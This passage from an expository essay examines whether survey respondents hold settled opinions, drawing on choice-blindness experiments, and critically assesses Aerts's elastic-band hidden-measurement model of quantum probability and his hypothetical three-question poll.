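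Smith doubts that a sharp line separates the two groups. Converse describes a non-attitude as anything from "no belief at all" to a hastily formed judgement. Someone who understands a question and reacts to it sincerely on the spot doesn't fit well into either half of his model.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman developed an account of such people in the early 1990s. In their view, most people have a collection of considerations on an issue, meaning reasons for leaning one way or the other, rather than a single true attitude. Many of these considerations conflict. A question brings some of them to mind, and the person answers from those. Someone who has four reasons to favour nuclear energy and one to oppose it, and answers from whichever comes to mind first, will say yes 80 per cent of the time. If half of the 100 people are like this and the other half have the reverse mix of reasons, the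 three interviews again produce the same numbers.

This account fits Aerts's unsettled respondents better than Converse's coin does, because it describes people forming an answer during the interview from considerations they already had. It also explains why earlier questions can push answers in a particular direction, since those questions bring some considerations to mind and not others. Coin-tossing and purely random mistakes would not produce such a pattern. The account explains less about the social side of an interview, such as the wish to please the interviewer or avoid looking ignorant, which may be why some people answer at all.

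### Defending the opposite answer

An experiment in Sweden suggests that people can explain an opinion at length without having held it all along. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers then asked them to read some of their answers aloud and explain them.

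A paper slip lightly glued to the first page of the questionnaire held the original statements. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed different statements underneath. Two of the statements they then read aloud meant the opposite of what they had rated, but their ratings were unchanged. A person who had strongly agreed that the government should not monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should.

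Participants missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69 per cent missed at least one. This failure to notice is known as choice blindness. The researchers counted a reversal as noticed even if the person mentioned a suspicion only after hearing about the trick. Independent raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53 per cent of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were more likely to notice reversals of strong opinions, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9.

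Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that these people had no real opinions to begin with, because that would mean that half of Swedes had no articulated attitudes on the most visible moral issues of the day. A more modest explanation is that people treat their own written answers as evidence of what they think. *Depolarizing American voters*, a similar study in the United States, suggests that participants unconsciously reason that either the answers are their true attitudes or they made several large errors. Participants in that study corrected 12 per cent of the changes in an experiment that used a paper trick, but 41 per cent in another that used a procedure less like a magic trick. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison is not conclusive.

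People may also keep part of their original opinion. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports that participants in Argentina were less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the change. Their voting intentions did not change either, contrary to earlier results from Sweden. So although choice blindness shows that a fluent defence of an answer is poor evidence that the person held that view beforehand, it does not show that the person formed their first answer during the survey.

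### Smoking and saying so

Aerts's example of a settled fact, whether a person smokes, raises a different problem, because people sometimes misreport facts about themselves. Smith cites studies that compared survey answers with official records and found that people overreport voting and having a library card, and underreport bankruptcy and drunken driving. Someone ashamed of smoking may likewise deny it. If 24 people in a sample smoke and 3 of them deny it, the survey records 21 smokers. That count can be wrong only because each person either smoked or didn't before being asked.

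Researchers can check such answers by measuring cotinine, a substance the body produces from nicotine, in saliva, blood or urine. A high level in someone who claims not to smoke suggests a false report, although nicotine patches and e-cigarettes also raise it. Cotinine disappears within days, so someone who last smoked three weeks ago will test negative. Breathing other people's smoke also leaves small amounts, so researchers must choose the level at which a result counts as positive.

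The wedding guest example raises another problem, which no laboratory test can solve. There is a fact about how many cigarettes she has smoked, and she may report it accurately, but the word "smoker" has no sharp boundary. Many American health surveys set one by counting adults as current smokers if they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives and now smoke every day or some days. Under this rule, someone smoking their ninetieth cigarette is not yet a smoker.

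If the survey lets the guest decide what counts as smoking, the interview can influence her answer. But a researcher can instead ask how many cigarettes she smoked last month, and the interview has no effect on that number. For someone who has never thought about nuclear energy, no similar question would recover an opinion. A researcher could at most find out what that person already believes about related matters, such as electricity prices or nuclear accidents.

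### Estimating how many people are settled

A researcher can only infer from people's answers how many of them are settled. In the example with three interviews, 48 of the 100 people changed their answer at least once. If nobody really changed their mind, at least those 48 had no fixed answer. On Converse's model, 36 of the other 52 are settled and 16 gave the same answer each time by chance. On Achen's view, all 100 have fixed opinions, but a vague question could have produced a different answer from any of them. For Zaller and Feldman, even the opinion may not be fixed. If "settled" means that the answer is fixed in advance, the same data are therefore compatible with 36 settled people or with none.

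Comparing random groups in different contexts gives a minimum number of unsettled people. Among YouGov's Labour voters, opposition to repeal was 13 percentage points higher when the question mentioned Conservative support. Leaving aside sampling error, at least 13 in every 100 must have been people who would have answered differently under the other wording. The number could be much higher, because opposite shifts cancel out. In the earlier example of brusque and friendly interviewers, the two counts of yes answers also differed by only 13, although 35 people were unsettled. To find the other 22, a researcher would have to interview the same people both ways, and the first interview might change the answers in the second.

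## A particle on a sphere and a breaking elastic band

A survey researcher cannot see whether a respondent already had an answer, but the imaginary machine that Aerts uses to explain quantum probabilities has no hidden interior. A small particle rests on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and its position is its state. To measure it, an experimenter picks any two opposite points on the sphere, say north and south, and stretches an elastic band of length 2 between them. The particle falls onto the band at a right angle and sticks to it. The band then breaks at an unpredictable point, and each piece snaps back to the end where it is fastened. The outcome is north or south, depending on which piece carries the particle.

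Let θ be the angle between the particle and the north end, as seen from the centre of the sphere. The particle lands on the band at a height of cos θ above the centre, so it lies 1 + cos θ from the south end and 1 − cos θ from the north end. If the band breaks south of the particle, the particle is still attached to the north end and travels there. When every point of the band is equally likely to break, the probability of north is the length of the southern stretch divided by the whole length:

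P(north) = (1 + cos θ)/2 = cos²(θ/2)

At 60 degrees, cos θ is 0.5. The particle lands 1.5 from the south end, and the probability of north is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

Quantum mechanics gives the same formula for spin, a property of particles such as electrons. A measurement of an electron's spin along any direction has only two possible results, up and down. If a measurement has just given "up" along one direction, the probability of "up" along another direction at an angle θ to the first is cos²(θ/2). The general rule behind such predictions is the Born rule, named after Max Born.

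The experimenter may know exactly where the particle is and still be unable to predict the outcome, because nobody knows where the band will break. Someone who knew it would break 0.2 above the centre could predict that a particle landing at 0.5 would go north. Each possible breaking point therefore defines a measurement with a fixed result. Aerts calls these hidden measurements and names his approach after them. The 0.75 reflects ignorance of the breaking point, not of the particle's position, which is why Aerts calls quantum probabilities epistemic. The 0.75 is non-epistemic only in the narrower sense that the particle was not at the north end before the measurement, so there was no existing result to be ignorant of.

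The measurement also moves the particle. If the particle starts at the north end, a north–south measurement is certain to give north. If the experimenter first measures along an east–west band, the particle goes east or west with probability 1/2 each. From either place, a north–south measurement gives north with probability 1/2, so the weighted average is also 1/2, compared with 1 without the east–west measurement. No single classical probability table can contain both figures if "north" is the same event in both cases. A defender of the classical rules will say that the events are different because the particle has moved, and in this example that is clearly true.

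### Bands that break only in the middle

Aerts then varies how much the experimenter doesn't know. In the simplest version of this ε-model, the band can break only within a distance ε of its centre, and all points in that stretch are equally likely to break. A particle that lands north of the stretch always goes north, and one that lands south of it always goes south. For a particle that lands on the breakable stretch, at height x,

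P(north) = (x + ε)/(2ε)

When ε = 1, the band can break anywhere along its length, and the formula reduces to the quantum one. When ε = 0.8, a particle at 60 degrees goes north with probability 1.3/1.6, or about 0.81. When ε is 0.5 or less, the same particle is certain to go north. Aerts also allows the breakable stretch to lie off-centre, at a height d, and then x − d replaces x in the formula.

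When ε is 0, the band always breaks at the same point and every outcome is predetermined, except when the particle lands exactly at that point. Aerts calls this the classical case. Yet one measurement can still change the result of another, even when nothing about the particle or the bands is unknown. For example, suppose a particle is 60 degrees from north, and a second band has one end at a point A, 60 degrees beyond the particle and so 120 degrees from north. Both bands break at the centre. A north–south measurement made straight away gives north. If the experimenter uses the second band first, the particle goes to A, and a north–south measurement then gives south.

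Aerts can still call this case classical because of how he defines conditional probability. He conditions on the outcome A by selecting the particles that would certainly go to A if measured, without measuring them. Czachor, in *On classical models of spin*, conditions on measurements that do take place. He concludes that the change of state is enough to break the classical rules, even when the experimenter knows everything about the measurement. Aerts traces quantum structure to both the disturbance and the ignorance about the measurement. The ignorance produces the particular quantum probabilities, but on Czachor's analysis the classical rules can fail without it.

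For values of ε between 0 and 1, the results may be neither classical nor quantum. Suppose the particle is equally likely to be anywhere on the sphere. The experimenter selects the positions from which it is certain to reach one end of a band, and then measures with a second band at 60 degrees to the first. The probability of reaching the nearer end of the second band is 0.67 when ε is 0 and 0.75 when ε is 1, but 0.78 when ε is about 0.71, which is higher than both.

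Aerts proved that no quantum model of a two-outcome system can reproduce a set of three such probabilities. For three ends U, V and W, with V midway between the others and 60 degrees from each, the probability is 0.78 for the neighbouring pairs and 0.22 for U and W. The quantum formula requires an angle of 56 degrees for 0.78 and 124 degrees for 0.22, but if U and W each lie 56 degrees from V, they can be at most 112 degrees apart. Aerts also shows that no classical model fits these numbers, and he applies them to a poll with three questions.

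### Certain and possible outcomes

The ε-model also makes it easy to prove the bounds that Aerts set on the share of yes answers in a poll. For any outcome, he defines the set of states in which it is certain to occur and the set of states in which it can occur. He calls these the eigenstate set and the possibility-state set. The first always lies inside the second. Let μ be a probability measure on the states, which describes what the experimenter knows about the particle's position. Then

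μ(certain) ≤ P(outcome) ≤ μ(possible)

To see this, divide the positions into three groups. Positions where the outcome is certain contribute their full weight to its probability, and positions where it is impossible contribute nothing. The remaining positions, where it may or may not occur, contribute between zero and their full weight. The lower bound therefore counts only the positions where the outcome is certain, and the upper bound also counts the remaining positions at full weight.

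If the particle is equally likely to be anywhere on the sphere, every height between −1 and 1 is equally likely, because the area of a slice of a sphere depends only on the slice's thickness. North is then certain for a share (1 − ε)/2 of the positions and possible for a share (1 + ε)/2, so the gap between the bounds is ε. By symmetry, the probability of north is 0.5 for every ε.

| ε | Chance of north for a particle at 60 degrees | Share of positions certain to give north | Share of positions that can give north |
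|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

In the quantum case the bounds are 0 and 1, so they exclude nothing. Only a particle exactly at the north end is certain to go north, and only one exactly at the south end is certain to go south.

The bounds meet when the undecided positions have a total probability of zero. For a randomly placed particle, this happens when ε is 0, but it can also happen with a larger ε. If ε is 0.5 and the experimenter knows that the particle lies within 60 degrees of either end, the undecided positions have zero probability, and both bounds equal the probability that the particle is near the north end. Whether a measurement is classical in Aerts's sense therefore depends on the possible states as well as on the band. Similarly, a poll question about nuclear energy would be classical if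 the population consisted of lifelong campaigners on the issue.

"Certain" here means more than "having probability 1". A randomly placed particle has probability 1 of missing a given breaking point, yet it could land exactly there. In *Reality and Probability*, Aerts argues that standard probability theory handles this difference badly, and proposes a calculus in which the value of a probability is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 instead of a single number.

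### Why should the band break evenly?

The quantum formula came from assuming that every point of the band is equally likely to break. A real elastic band breaks more easily where it is thin. For an uneven band, the probability of north is the total chance of a break anywhere south of the particle, and thinning the band in the right places could produce almost any rule that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Since the way the band breaks largely determines the rule, Aerts needed a reason to assume even breaking.

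He conjectured that a quantum measurement is an average over every possible kind of band. He and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi extended the idea to experiments on human judgement. In *The unreasonable success of quantum probability I* (Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2014), they point out that each participant chooses in their own way, as if a physicist used a different apparatus for each particle. The published percentages average over all these ways of choosing, which may be why quantum formulas fit such data. This explanation works only if individual peculiarities cancel out. If most people's "bands" were weakest in the middle, for instance, the average band would be too.

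There are infinitely many ways for a band to be uneven, so it isn't obvious what an average over all of them means. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had described this kind of difficulty in 1889. He asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it, and gave three answers:

- If one end of the chord is fixed and the other is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
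- If the chord's direction is fixed and it is equally likely to cross the perpendicular diameter at any point, the probability is 1/2, because the middle half of the diameter gives long chords.
- If the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the disc, the probability is 1/4, because the midpoint must lie in a circle of half the radius.

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox*, divide the puzzle into two problems. The "easy" problem is to specify what someone throws at the circle, such as a long stick or two pebbles. The "hard" problem is to take a "universal average" over all the ways of throwing it. The answer is 1/2 for the stick, 1/3 for two pebbles that land on the circle, and 1/4 for one pebble that lands inside it and marks the midpoint. These are Bertrand's three answers, so the choice between them depends entirely on the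 easy problem.

*The Extended Bloch Representation of Quantum Mechanics and the Hidden-Measurement Solution* (2014) applies the same average to the elastic band. It divides the band into n cells of equal length and makes each cell either breakable or unbreakable. At least one cell has to be breakable, which leaves 2ⁿ − 1 possible bands. The paper gives all the bands the same weight, averages their outcome probabilities, and lets n grow without limit. With two cells there are three bands. The chance of a break in the southern cell is 1 if only that cell can break, 0 if only the northern one can, and 1/2 if both can, so the average is 1/2. With four cells there are 15 bands, and each cell has an average chance of 1/4. A particle at 60 degrees lands with three cells to its south, so the probability of north is 3/4, as the Born rule requires.

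### Shackel's objections and the 2026 reply

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel examined this argument in *Bertrand's paradox and the principle of indifference* (2024). The principle holds that events have equal probabilities if we have no reason to discriminate between them. Shackel regards Bertrand's chords as a general threat to it when the possibilities form a continuum. *Are quantum measurements universal?* (Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) summarises Shackel's objections to the universal average and replies to them.

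Shackel saw no justification for using equal cells, only two levels of breakability, and equal weights. He also noticed that the average is the same for every n, so taking the limit changes nothing and the theorem looks trivial. The argument that cells can approximate every possible band contained a logical error, because the approximation could change with the part of the band under consideration. Finally, the result depends on how one labels the possibilities, which is the same problem Bertrand raised.

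Sassoli de Bianchi accepts that there was a slip and corrects it. He also replaces the list of bands with a symmetry condition. A band can be cut into equal cells and glued back together in a different order. A random choice of band is "indifferent" if every such rearrangement is as likely as the original. Swapping any two cells then makes no difference, so they must have the same average chance of containing the break. The chances of all n cells add up to 1, so on average the band breaks in each cell with probability 1/n. This holds for any number of levels of breakability, without taking a limit.

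The condition excludes some choices, including one that Aerts tried in 1998. He picked the width and position of the breakable stretch at random, with all permitted pairs of ε and d equally likely. Few of these stretches reach the ends of the band, so the average band breaks most easily in the middle. For a particle at 60 degrees, Sassoli de Bianchi's version of the formula gives a probability of about 0.83 instead of 0.75.

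Another of Sassoli de Bianchi's theorems limits the reply. He proves that every indifferent choice either always picks the even band or sometimes picks bands that have a nonzero chance of breaking at particular points. The simplest example of the second kind is to pick one breaking point at random, evenly along the band, which is the original machine. He admits that his main result may look almost tautological, but maintains that it derives even breaking from a more general assumption. The derivation adds clarity, but it gives a reader who doubts that nature treats all parts of the band alike no new reason to believe it.

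The theorem about length matters more for Bertrand's problem. Suppose someone may also stretch or compress the pieces before gluing them back, and the average must still stay the same. Any interval could then take the place of any other, so all intervals would have the same chance c of containing the break. But an interval contains two smaller ones that do not overlap, so c would have to be at least 2c. This is possible only if c is 0, and then the chances could not add up to 1. Indifference therefore needs a prior notion of length, which the set of possible bands cannot provide.

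The choice of measure changes the result. If someone picks an angle uniformly at random between 0 and 180 degrees and breaks the band at the height of the corresponding point on the sphere, a particle at 60 degrees goes north with probability 120/180, or 2/3. Sassoli de Bianchi replies that ordinary length is the natural measure because it comes from the geometry of quantum states. This is reasonable for spin, but it assumes part of quantum mechanics. Nobody has a comparable measure for the considerations in a respondent's mind, so Shackel's objection still holds for opinion polls.

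The model also assumes that the particle falls perpendicularly onto the band. If the particle landed elsewhere on the band, a band equally likely to break at any point would give a different probability, and the universal average does not determine where the particle lands.

The reply suggests a test. If an apparatus kept the same uneven band for several measurements, successive identical particles would tend to give the same result. In the extreme case of a band that always breaks at one unknown point, two particles at 60 degrees would both go north with probability 0.75, rather than 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. Thomas Durt and colleagues looked for a memory of this general kind in experiments with atoms and found none. This result counts against a lasting hidden interaction, but it is expected if every measurement begins with a new band.

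### Averaging over unknown contexts

Claudio Garola, a physicist at the University of Salento, reaches a similar conclusion without a band. In *An epistemic interpretation of quantum probability via contextuality*, he starts from the fact that one laboratory procedure can correspond to many microscopic situations, which he calls μ-contexts. The experimenter controls the procedure but not the μ-context. A statement such as "this object has property E" is true or false only relative to a μ-context. Within each one, the probability of E obeys the classical rules. What the laboratory measures is the average:

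P(E) = the sum, over all μ-contexts, of (probability of the μ-context) × (probability of E in it)

If a procedure has two equally likely μ-contexts, and E has probability 0.9 in one and 0.6 in the other, the measured probability is 0.75. This probability reflects ignorance of both the μ-context and the object.

Such numbers need not obey Kolmogorov's axioms, because some properties need different procedures and each procedure has its own μ-contexts. Each number can then be an ordinary average even though no single population could produce them all, as with the three survey samples that each answered a different pair of questions and gave matching answers only 20 per cent of the time. Garola attributes this to averaging, but averaging alone cannot explain it, since an average of classical probabilities for the same events is also classical.

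Garola (2020), in *Kolmogorovian versus non-Kolmogorovian probabilities in contextual theories*, compares this with the elastic band. He does not assume that all the unknown possibilities are equally likely, so he does not need the argument about length. Without that assumption, however, his scheme does not explain why the averages should follow the Born rule. He shows that quantum probabilities can be averages of this kind if quantum mechanics belongs to the class of theories he describes. He also treats the usual description of an object's state as incomplete, whereas in Aerts's machine the experimenter can know the particle's state completely. His account is thus closer to the dispositional objection, which holds that there was already a fact about what the respondent would say to this interviewer.

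### What the machine shows about quantum physics

Aerts's machine is a counterexample to the claim that probabilities of the quantum form can never come from ignorance, and it need not resemble an electron to refute that claim. It is not evidence that electrons contain anything like a band, because very different mechanisms give the same formula. Czachor analyses a version by Aerts in which a positive charge sits on the sphere and the experimenter divides a fixed amount of negative charge at random between the north and south ends. The positive charge moves towards the end that pulls harder. At 60 degrees from north, it is √3 times as far from the south end as from the north end, so each unit of charge in the south pulls only a third as hard. The positive charge therefore moves north unless the north end receives less than a quarter of the negative charge, and the probability of north is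 again 3/4.

The approach also works for more than two outcomes. For three, a triangular membrane replaces the band. *The hidden measurement formalism* states that the Brussels group has shown how to build a hidden-measurement model for any quantum system. The same paper argues that Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which quantum theory seems to leave a cat neither alive nor dead, is no longer a paradox, because large objects can have a classical description with a small ε. But the model does not explain why a cat should have a small ε and an electron a large one.

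Entangled particles present a harder problem. In quantum mechanics, such particles have a joint state that cannot be split into a separate state for each, and measurements on them give correlated results even when the particles are far apart. In 1964 John Bell proved that these correlations have a limit if each result depends only on local conditions and whatever the particles shared beforehand. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations beyond that limit, and experiments have confirmed them.

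Sassoli de Bianchi holds that theorems against hidden variables do not affect hidden measurements, because those theorems concern unknown properties of the particle and not of the apparatus. That defence works for a single sphere but not for two distant ones, because Bell's limit also applies to unknown factors in the measuring devices, as long as neither measurement influences the other. Two separate spheres with separate bands therefore cannot reproduce the observed correlations. A mechanical model could do so if a rod joined the spheres and one measurement moved both particles, but physicists find the same correlations when the measurements are too far apart for light to travel between them in time.

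Aerts does not claim to have removed this difficulty. *The hidden measurement formalism* treats non-locality as a basic feature of nature. In this view, a particle generally has no location until a detector gives it one, so two entangled particles need not be separate things in separate places. Aerts (1999), in *Quantum Mechanics*, adds that standard quantum theory is incomplete because it cannot describe systems that really are separate. For entangled particles, then, the machine loses its main attraction, because nobody can point to the part that connects them.

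## A poll with three questions

Aerts also used his machine to model people answering an opinion poll. The particle's position stands for a person's state of mind, each elastic band for a question, and its two ends for the answers yes and no. In the 1995 paper on quantum structures, Aerts chose three questions on which he expected many people to have no fixed opinion: whether they favour nuclear energy, whether legalising soft drugs is a good idea, and whether capitalism is better than social democracy.

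The poll is hypothetical. Aerts assumed that half the respondents answer yes to each question. On each, 15 per cent have already settled on yes, 15 per cent have settled on no, and the other 70 per cent form their answer when asked. He chose these figures to fit the ε-model with ε = √2/2, or about 0.71. Aerts and colleagues reused them in 2003. The poll can therefore show which patterns of answers are mathematically possible, but not how people answer in practice.

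In the model, a person is settled on an answer if the particle lies within 45 degrees of the end of the band that represents that answer. Each answer therefore has its own region of the sphere, and some of these regions overlap, which gives 13 types of respondent. One type is settled in favour of nuclear energy but has no settled view on the other two questions, another is settled in favour of both legal soft drugs and capitalism, and a third has no settled view on anything. Nobody is settled on all three questions, because no point on the sphere is close enough to an end of all three bands.

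### Why no single classical model fits

Aerts derives three conditional probabilities from the model. Given a yes on capitalism, the probability of a yes on soft drugs is 0.78, and the probability of a yes on nuclear energy is 0.22. Given a yes on soft drugs, the probability of a no on nuclear energy is 0.22. (What "given a yes" means here turns out to matter a great deal.)

Suppose that one classical model contains all these numbers. Let U, V and W be the sets of people who say yes to nuclear energy, soft drugs and capitalism. Each set has probability 0.5, so

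P(V and W) = 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.39

P(U and W) = 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11

P(V and not U) = 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11

According to the first line, 39 per cent of people say yes to both soft drugs and capitalism. According to the second, at most 11 per cent say yes to both capitalism and nuclear energy. So at least 28 per cent must say yes to soft drugs and capitalism but no to nuclear energy. But everyone in this group says yes to soft drugs and no to nuclear energy, and according to the third line at most 11 per cent of people do that. The probability of belonging to this group would have to be at least 0.28 and at most 0.11, so no such model exists.

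The figures for any two of the questions are consistent. For soft drugs and capitalism, a table with 39 per cent yes to both, 39 per cent no to both and 11 per cent in each mixed cell reproduces all the figures. It also satisfies the law of total probability, since 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.5. The contradiction appears only when the three tables, one for each pair of questions, have to describe the same people.

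The paper mistakenly places the three yes ends 120 degrees apart. At that angle, the ε-model gives 0.22 for soft drugs and capitalism, not 0.78. The paper's numbers are correct if the yes end for soft drugs lies midway between the other two, 60 degrees from each, with 120 degrees between nuclear energy and capitalism. The paper's description of the respondents supports this correction, because at 120 degrees nobody could be settled in favour of both soft drugs and capitalism.

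The slip does not affect the theorem, because one arrangement becomes the other if the two ends of the soft-drugs band are swapped, which is like asking people whether soft drugs should stay illegal. By the proof's figures, only 22 per cent of people would then give matching answers to any given pair of questions. The three rates of agreement would add up to 0.66, but in a classical model they must add up to at least 1.

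### Other values of ε

The same calculation works for any ε. With the corrected angles, let p be the probability of a yes on soft drugs given a yes on capitalism. The disputed event has a probability of at least p − 0.5 and at most (1 − p)/2. These limits are compatible only if p is no greater than 2/3.

| ε | p | The event must have at least | The event can have at most | Share of people settled on yes |
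|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

When ε is 0, p is exactly 2/3 and both limits are 1/6, so a classical model only just fits. When ε is 1, which gives the quantum probabilities, no value can satisfy both limits. Aerts reports that the classical model fails for every ε above 0.

A two-dimensional quantum model, the kind that describes an electron's spin, can slightly exceed the classical limit on p, but it cannot reach the invented poll's 0.78. As with the particle on the sphere, two steps of 56 degrees, from nuclear energy to soft drugs and from there to capitalism, cannot cover the 124 degrees that a probability of 0.22 requires. Aerts proves the same thing with algebra by showing that the model would need an angle with a cosine of −1.27, which is impossible because no cosine is below −1. The highest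 possible p is 0.75, where two steps of 60 degrees cover exactly the 120 degrees required.

### Who counts as having said yes

The proof multiplies 0.78 by 0.5, but the numbers describe different groups of people. Aerts defines conditioning on an answer as selecting those who would certainly give it if asked. The 0.78 is therefore the probability that someone settled in favour of capitalism says yes to soft drugs. Only 15 per cent of respondents are settled in favour of capitalism. The 0.5 is the probability that a respondent, settled or not, says yes to capitalism, and most who say yes make up their minds during the interview.

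Suppose 1,000 people take part. Of the 150 who are settled in favour of capitalism, 117 say yes to soft drugs and 33 say yes to nuclear energy, so at least 84 must say yes to soft drugs and no to nuclear energy. Of the 150 who are settled in favour of soft drugs, 33 say no to nuclear energy. These figures are compatible. At most 33 of the 84 can be settled in favour of soft drugs, so at least 51 must have decided in favour of soft drugs when asked. The proof leaves out this possibility because it assumes that everyone who says yes to soft drugs was certain to say it.

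The ε-model also gives the figures that the proof should have used. Suppose that each person has an independent breaking point for every question, and that answering one question does not move the particle. The 500 people who say yes to capitalism then consist of 150 settled supporters and 350 who were unsettled. About 63 per cent of the 500 say yes to soft drugs, not 78 per cent, and about 37 per cent say yes to nuclear energy. With these figures, the probability of the disputed event is between 0.13 and 0.19, so there is no contradiction, even though 70 per cent of people still form their answer to each question when asked. A large number of unsettled respondents is therefore not enough to rule out the classical model.

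The table for different values of ε shows the same problem. When ε is 0, half the people are settled on yes and half say yes, so the proof multiplies the right numbers and there is no contradiction. When ε is 1, nobody is settled except at a single point of the sphere, and the condition has probability zero. Aerts's formula for conditioning then divides by zero, but the proof still uses 0.5 as the probability of the condition.

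In 1992, Czachor had raised this objection to an earlier version of the proof. He replaced the condition that the particle is at an exact point with one that it lies in a short interval around that point. The new condition has a small probability of its own. When he multiplied by that probability instead of 0.5, the constraints no longer contradicted each other.

### Asking the questions in sequence

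Aerts's conclusion can survive this objection if the pollster asks the questions one after another. Half the respondents say yes to capitalism, and in the machine this moves all of them to the yes end of that band. They are now certain to say yes to capitalism if asked again, so 0.5 is the right number to multiply by. Because they are all exactly at the end, instead of spread over the region around it, the probability that they then say yes to soft drugs is higher than 0.78:

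(0.5 + 0.71)/(2 × 0.71) = 0.85

Suppose that 3,000 people take part in three groups of 1,000, and each group answers two of the questions. The machine predicts these results:

| First question, then second | Yes, yes | Yes, no | No, yes | No, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism, then soft drugs | 427 | 73 | 73 | 427 |
| Capitalism, then nuclear energy | 73 | 427 | 427 | 73 |
| Soft drugs, then nuclear energy | 427 | 73 | 73 | 427 |

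If "yes to soft drugs" is the same event in the first and third rows, the contradiction is worse than before, because the disputed event would need a probability of at least 0.35 and at most 0.07. These figures are predicted frequencies of actual answers, so the objection about settled people no longer applies. A pollster who compared only the totals would find no order effect, because 500 people in each group say yes to each question whether it comes first or second.

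The classical reply is that the first and third rows describe different events, because people answer the soft-drugs question after one about capitalism in the first row and before it in the third. Czachor says that whether such a system is classical depends on the question being asked. The probabilities obey the classical rules if the question is what two measurements would give in the system's present state, but not if it is what one measurement gives after another has produced a certain result. *Wigner's inequality for conditional probabilities and nonexistence of a realistic model* likewise treats Aerts's machine as a model of successive measurements, not simultaneous ones.

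After the first question, the particle is at one end of the capitalism band, at least 60 degrees from the ends of the other two. A person is settled only within 45 degrees of an end, so everyone who has answered the capitalism question is now unsettled on nuclear energy and soft drugs, even people who firmly supported nuclear power a minute earlier. This is unrealistic, because a lifelong campaigner for nuclear power would not lose that opinion by answering a question about capitalism. A realistic model would have to let the first answer move people much less, and the contradiction might then disappear.

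### One question alone

A single question always has a classical model, as the die in the cup does. For the earlier nuclear survey, the model is a sample space with two elements, yes and no, with probabilities 0.31 and 0.69. It works whether the 31 people who said yes were lifelong supporters, formed their opinion during the interview, or tossed a coin.

Aerts (1999), in *The stuff the world is made of*, accepts this point in an example about walnuts. Someone cracks walnuts by pressing them between their palms and eats the good ones. Some nuts were mildewed before anyone touched them. Others get crushed, depending partly on how the person presses. If 10 of 100 nuts are mildewed and another 20 get crushed, the person eats 70, so the probability of a nut being eaten is 0.7, an ordinary probability. Aerts holds that the crushed nuts call for a different kind of probability from the mildewed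 ones, but he grants that one experiment cannot prove it. He says a formal proof needs at least three experiments with two outcomes each.

That number applies to proofs like his, in which the totals stay the same. Two questions can be enough if asking one changes the total for the other, as in the imaginary survey where asking about smoking raised support for nuclear energy from 31 to 38 per cent.

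Aerts adds that, although three experiments are needed, the non-classical behaviour still arises because the experiment creates something new. The version of the poll in which answering does not move the particle counts against this, because people in it create most of their answers on the spot and yet all the probabilities are classical. The contradiction also requires that answering one question changes how people answer the next.

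In 2018, Aerts and colleagues argued more directly that probabilities for outcomes produced by a measurement cannot be Kolmogorovian, because Kolmogorovian probability formalises ignorance of properties that were already actual. That may have been the theory's original purpose, but Kolmogorov's axioms concern only sets and the numbers assigned to them, and do not require an outcome to exist before it is measured.

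### A larger classical model

Each arrangement of questions has its own classical model, so a pollster can combine the models by recording which questions each person heard. The table of 3,000 people is already such a combined model. Its sample space has twelve elements, one for each combination of question order and answers. The probability that a person drawn at random heard about capitalism first and said yes twice is 427/3,000. "Yes to soft drugs after capitalism" and "yes to soft drugs, asked first" are now different subsets, so no person has to belong to both. The pollster can recover the machine's predictions by conditioning on the order. For example, among the 1,000 people in the first row, the probability of two yes answers is 0.427.

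This method works for quantum physics in general. L. E. Szabó conjectured that only classical probabilities appear in real experiments if the choice of measurement counts as part of the result, an idea he called "Kolmogorovian censorship". Bana and Durt confirmed the conjecture in *Proof of Kolmogorovian Censorship*. Their proof assumes that the choice of measurement follows an ordinary probability distribution, and that experimenters perform measurements together only when quantum mechanics allows it. They build a separate classical probability space for each set of measurements that can take place together, then join the spaces, weighting each by how often the experimenter chooses that set.

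Their main example is an experiment on pairs of distant particles, with two possible measurements on each side. In a classical model, a certain sum of joint probabilities minus individual ones cannot exceed 0. The quantum probabilities give

3/8 + 3/8 + 3/8 − 0 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/8

which breaks the rule. But each of these numbers is a probability given that a particular measurement takes place. If a coin toss selects the measurement on each side, any particular pair of measurements happens a quarter of the time and any individual one half the time. The probabilities of actually seeing the results are then lower:

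3/32 + 3/32 + 3/32 − 0 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −7/32

This obeys the rule. The numbers that break it remain, but they are now conditional probabilities for different experimental conditions.

A model of this kind doesn't have to specify how people would have answered a question they never heard. *CHSH inequality* (2014) describes a version for physics that formally includes results for two measurements that can't be made together, but the probability of finding definite results for both is zero. In a poll, someone who hears only the nuclear question would count as neither a yes nor a no on soft drugs. A person can therefore accept the larger model without believing that everyone has a hidden answer to every question.

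Aerts's machine has a still larger model, because its workings are fully known. The sample space lists the particle's starting position, the order of the questions and the point where each band breaks, which together determine every answer. In a sense, Aerts supplied this larger classical model himself. *Ontological models and the interpretation of contextuality* (2007) notes that his models treat the measuring device as part of the reality to be described, and therefore do not fit the usual framework for hidden states.

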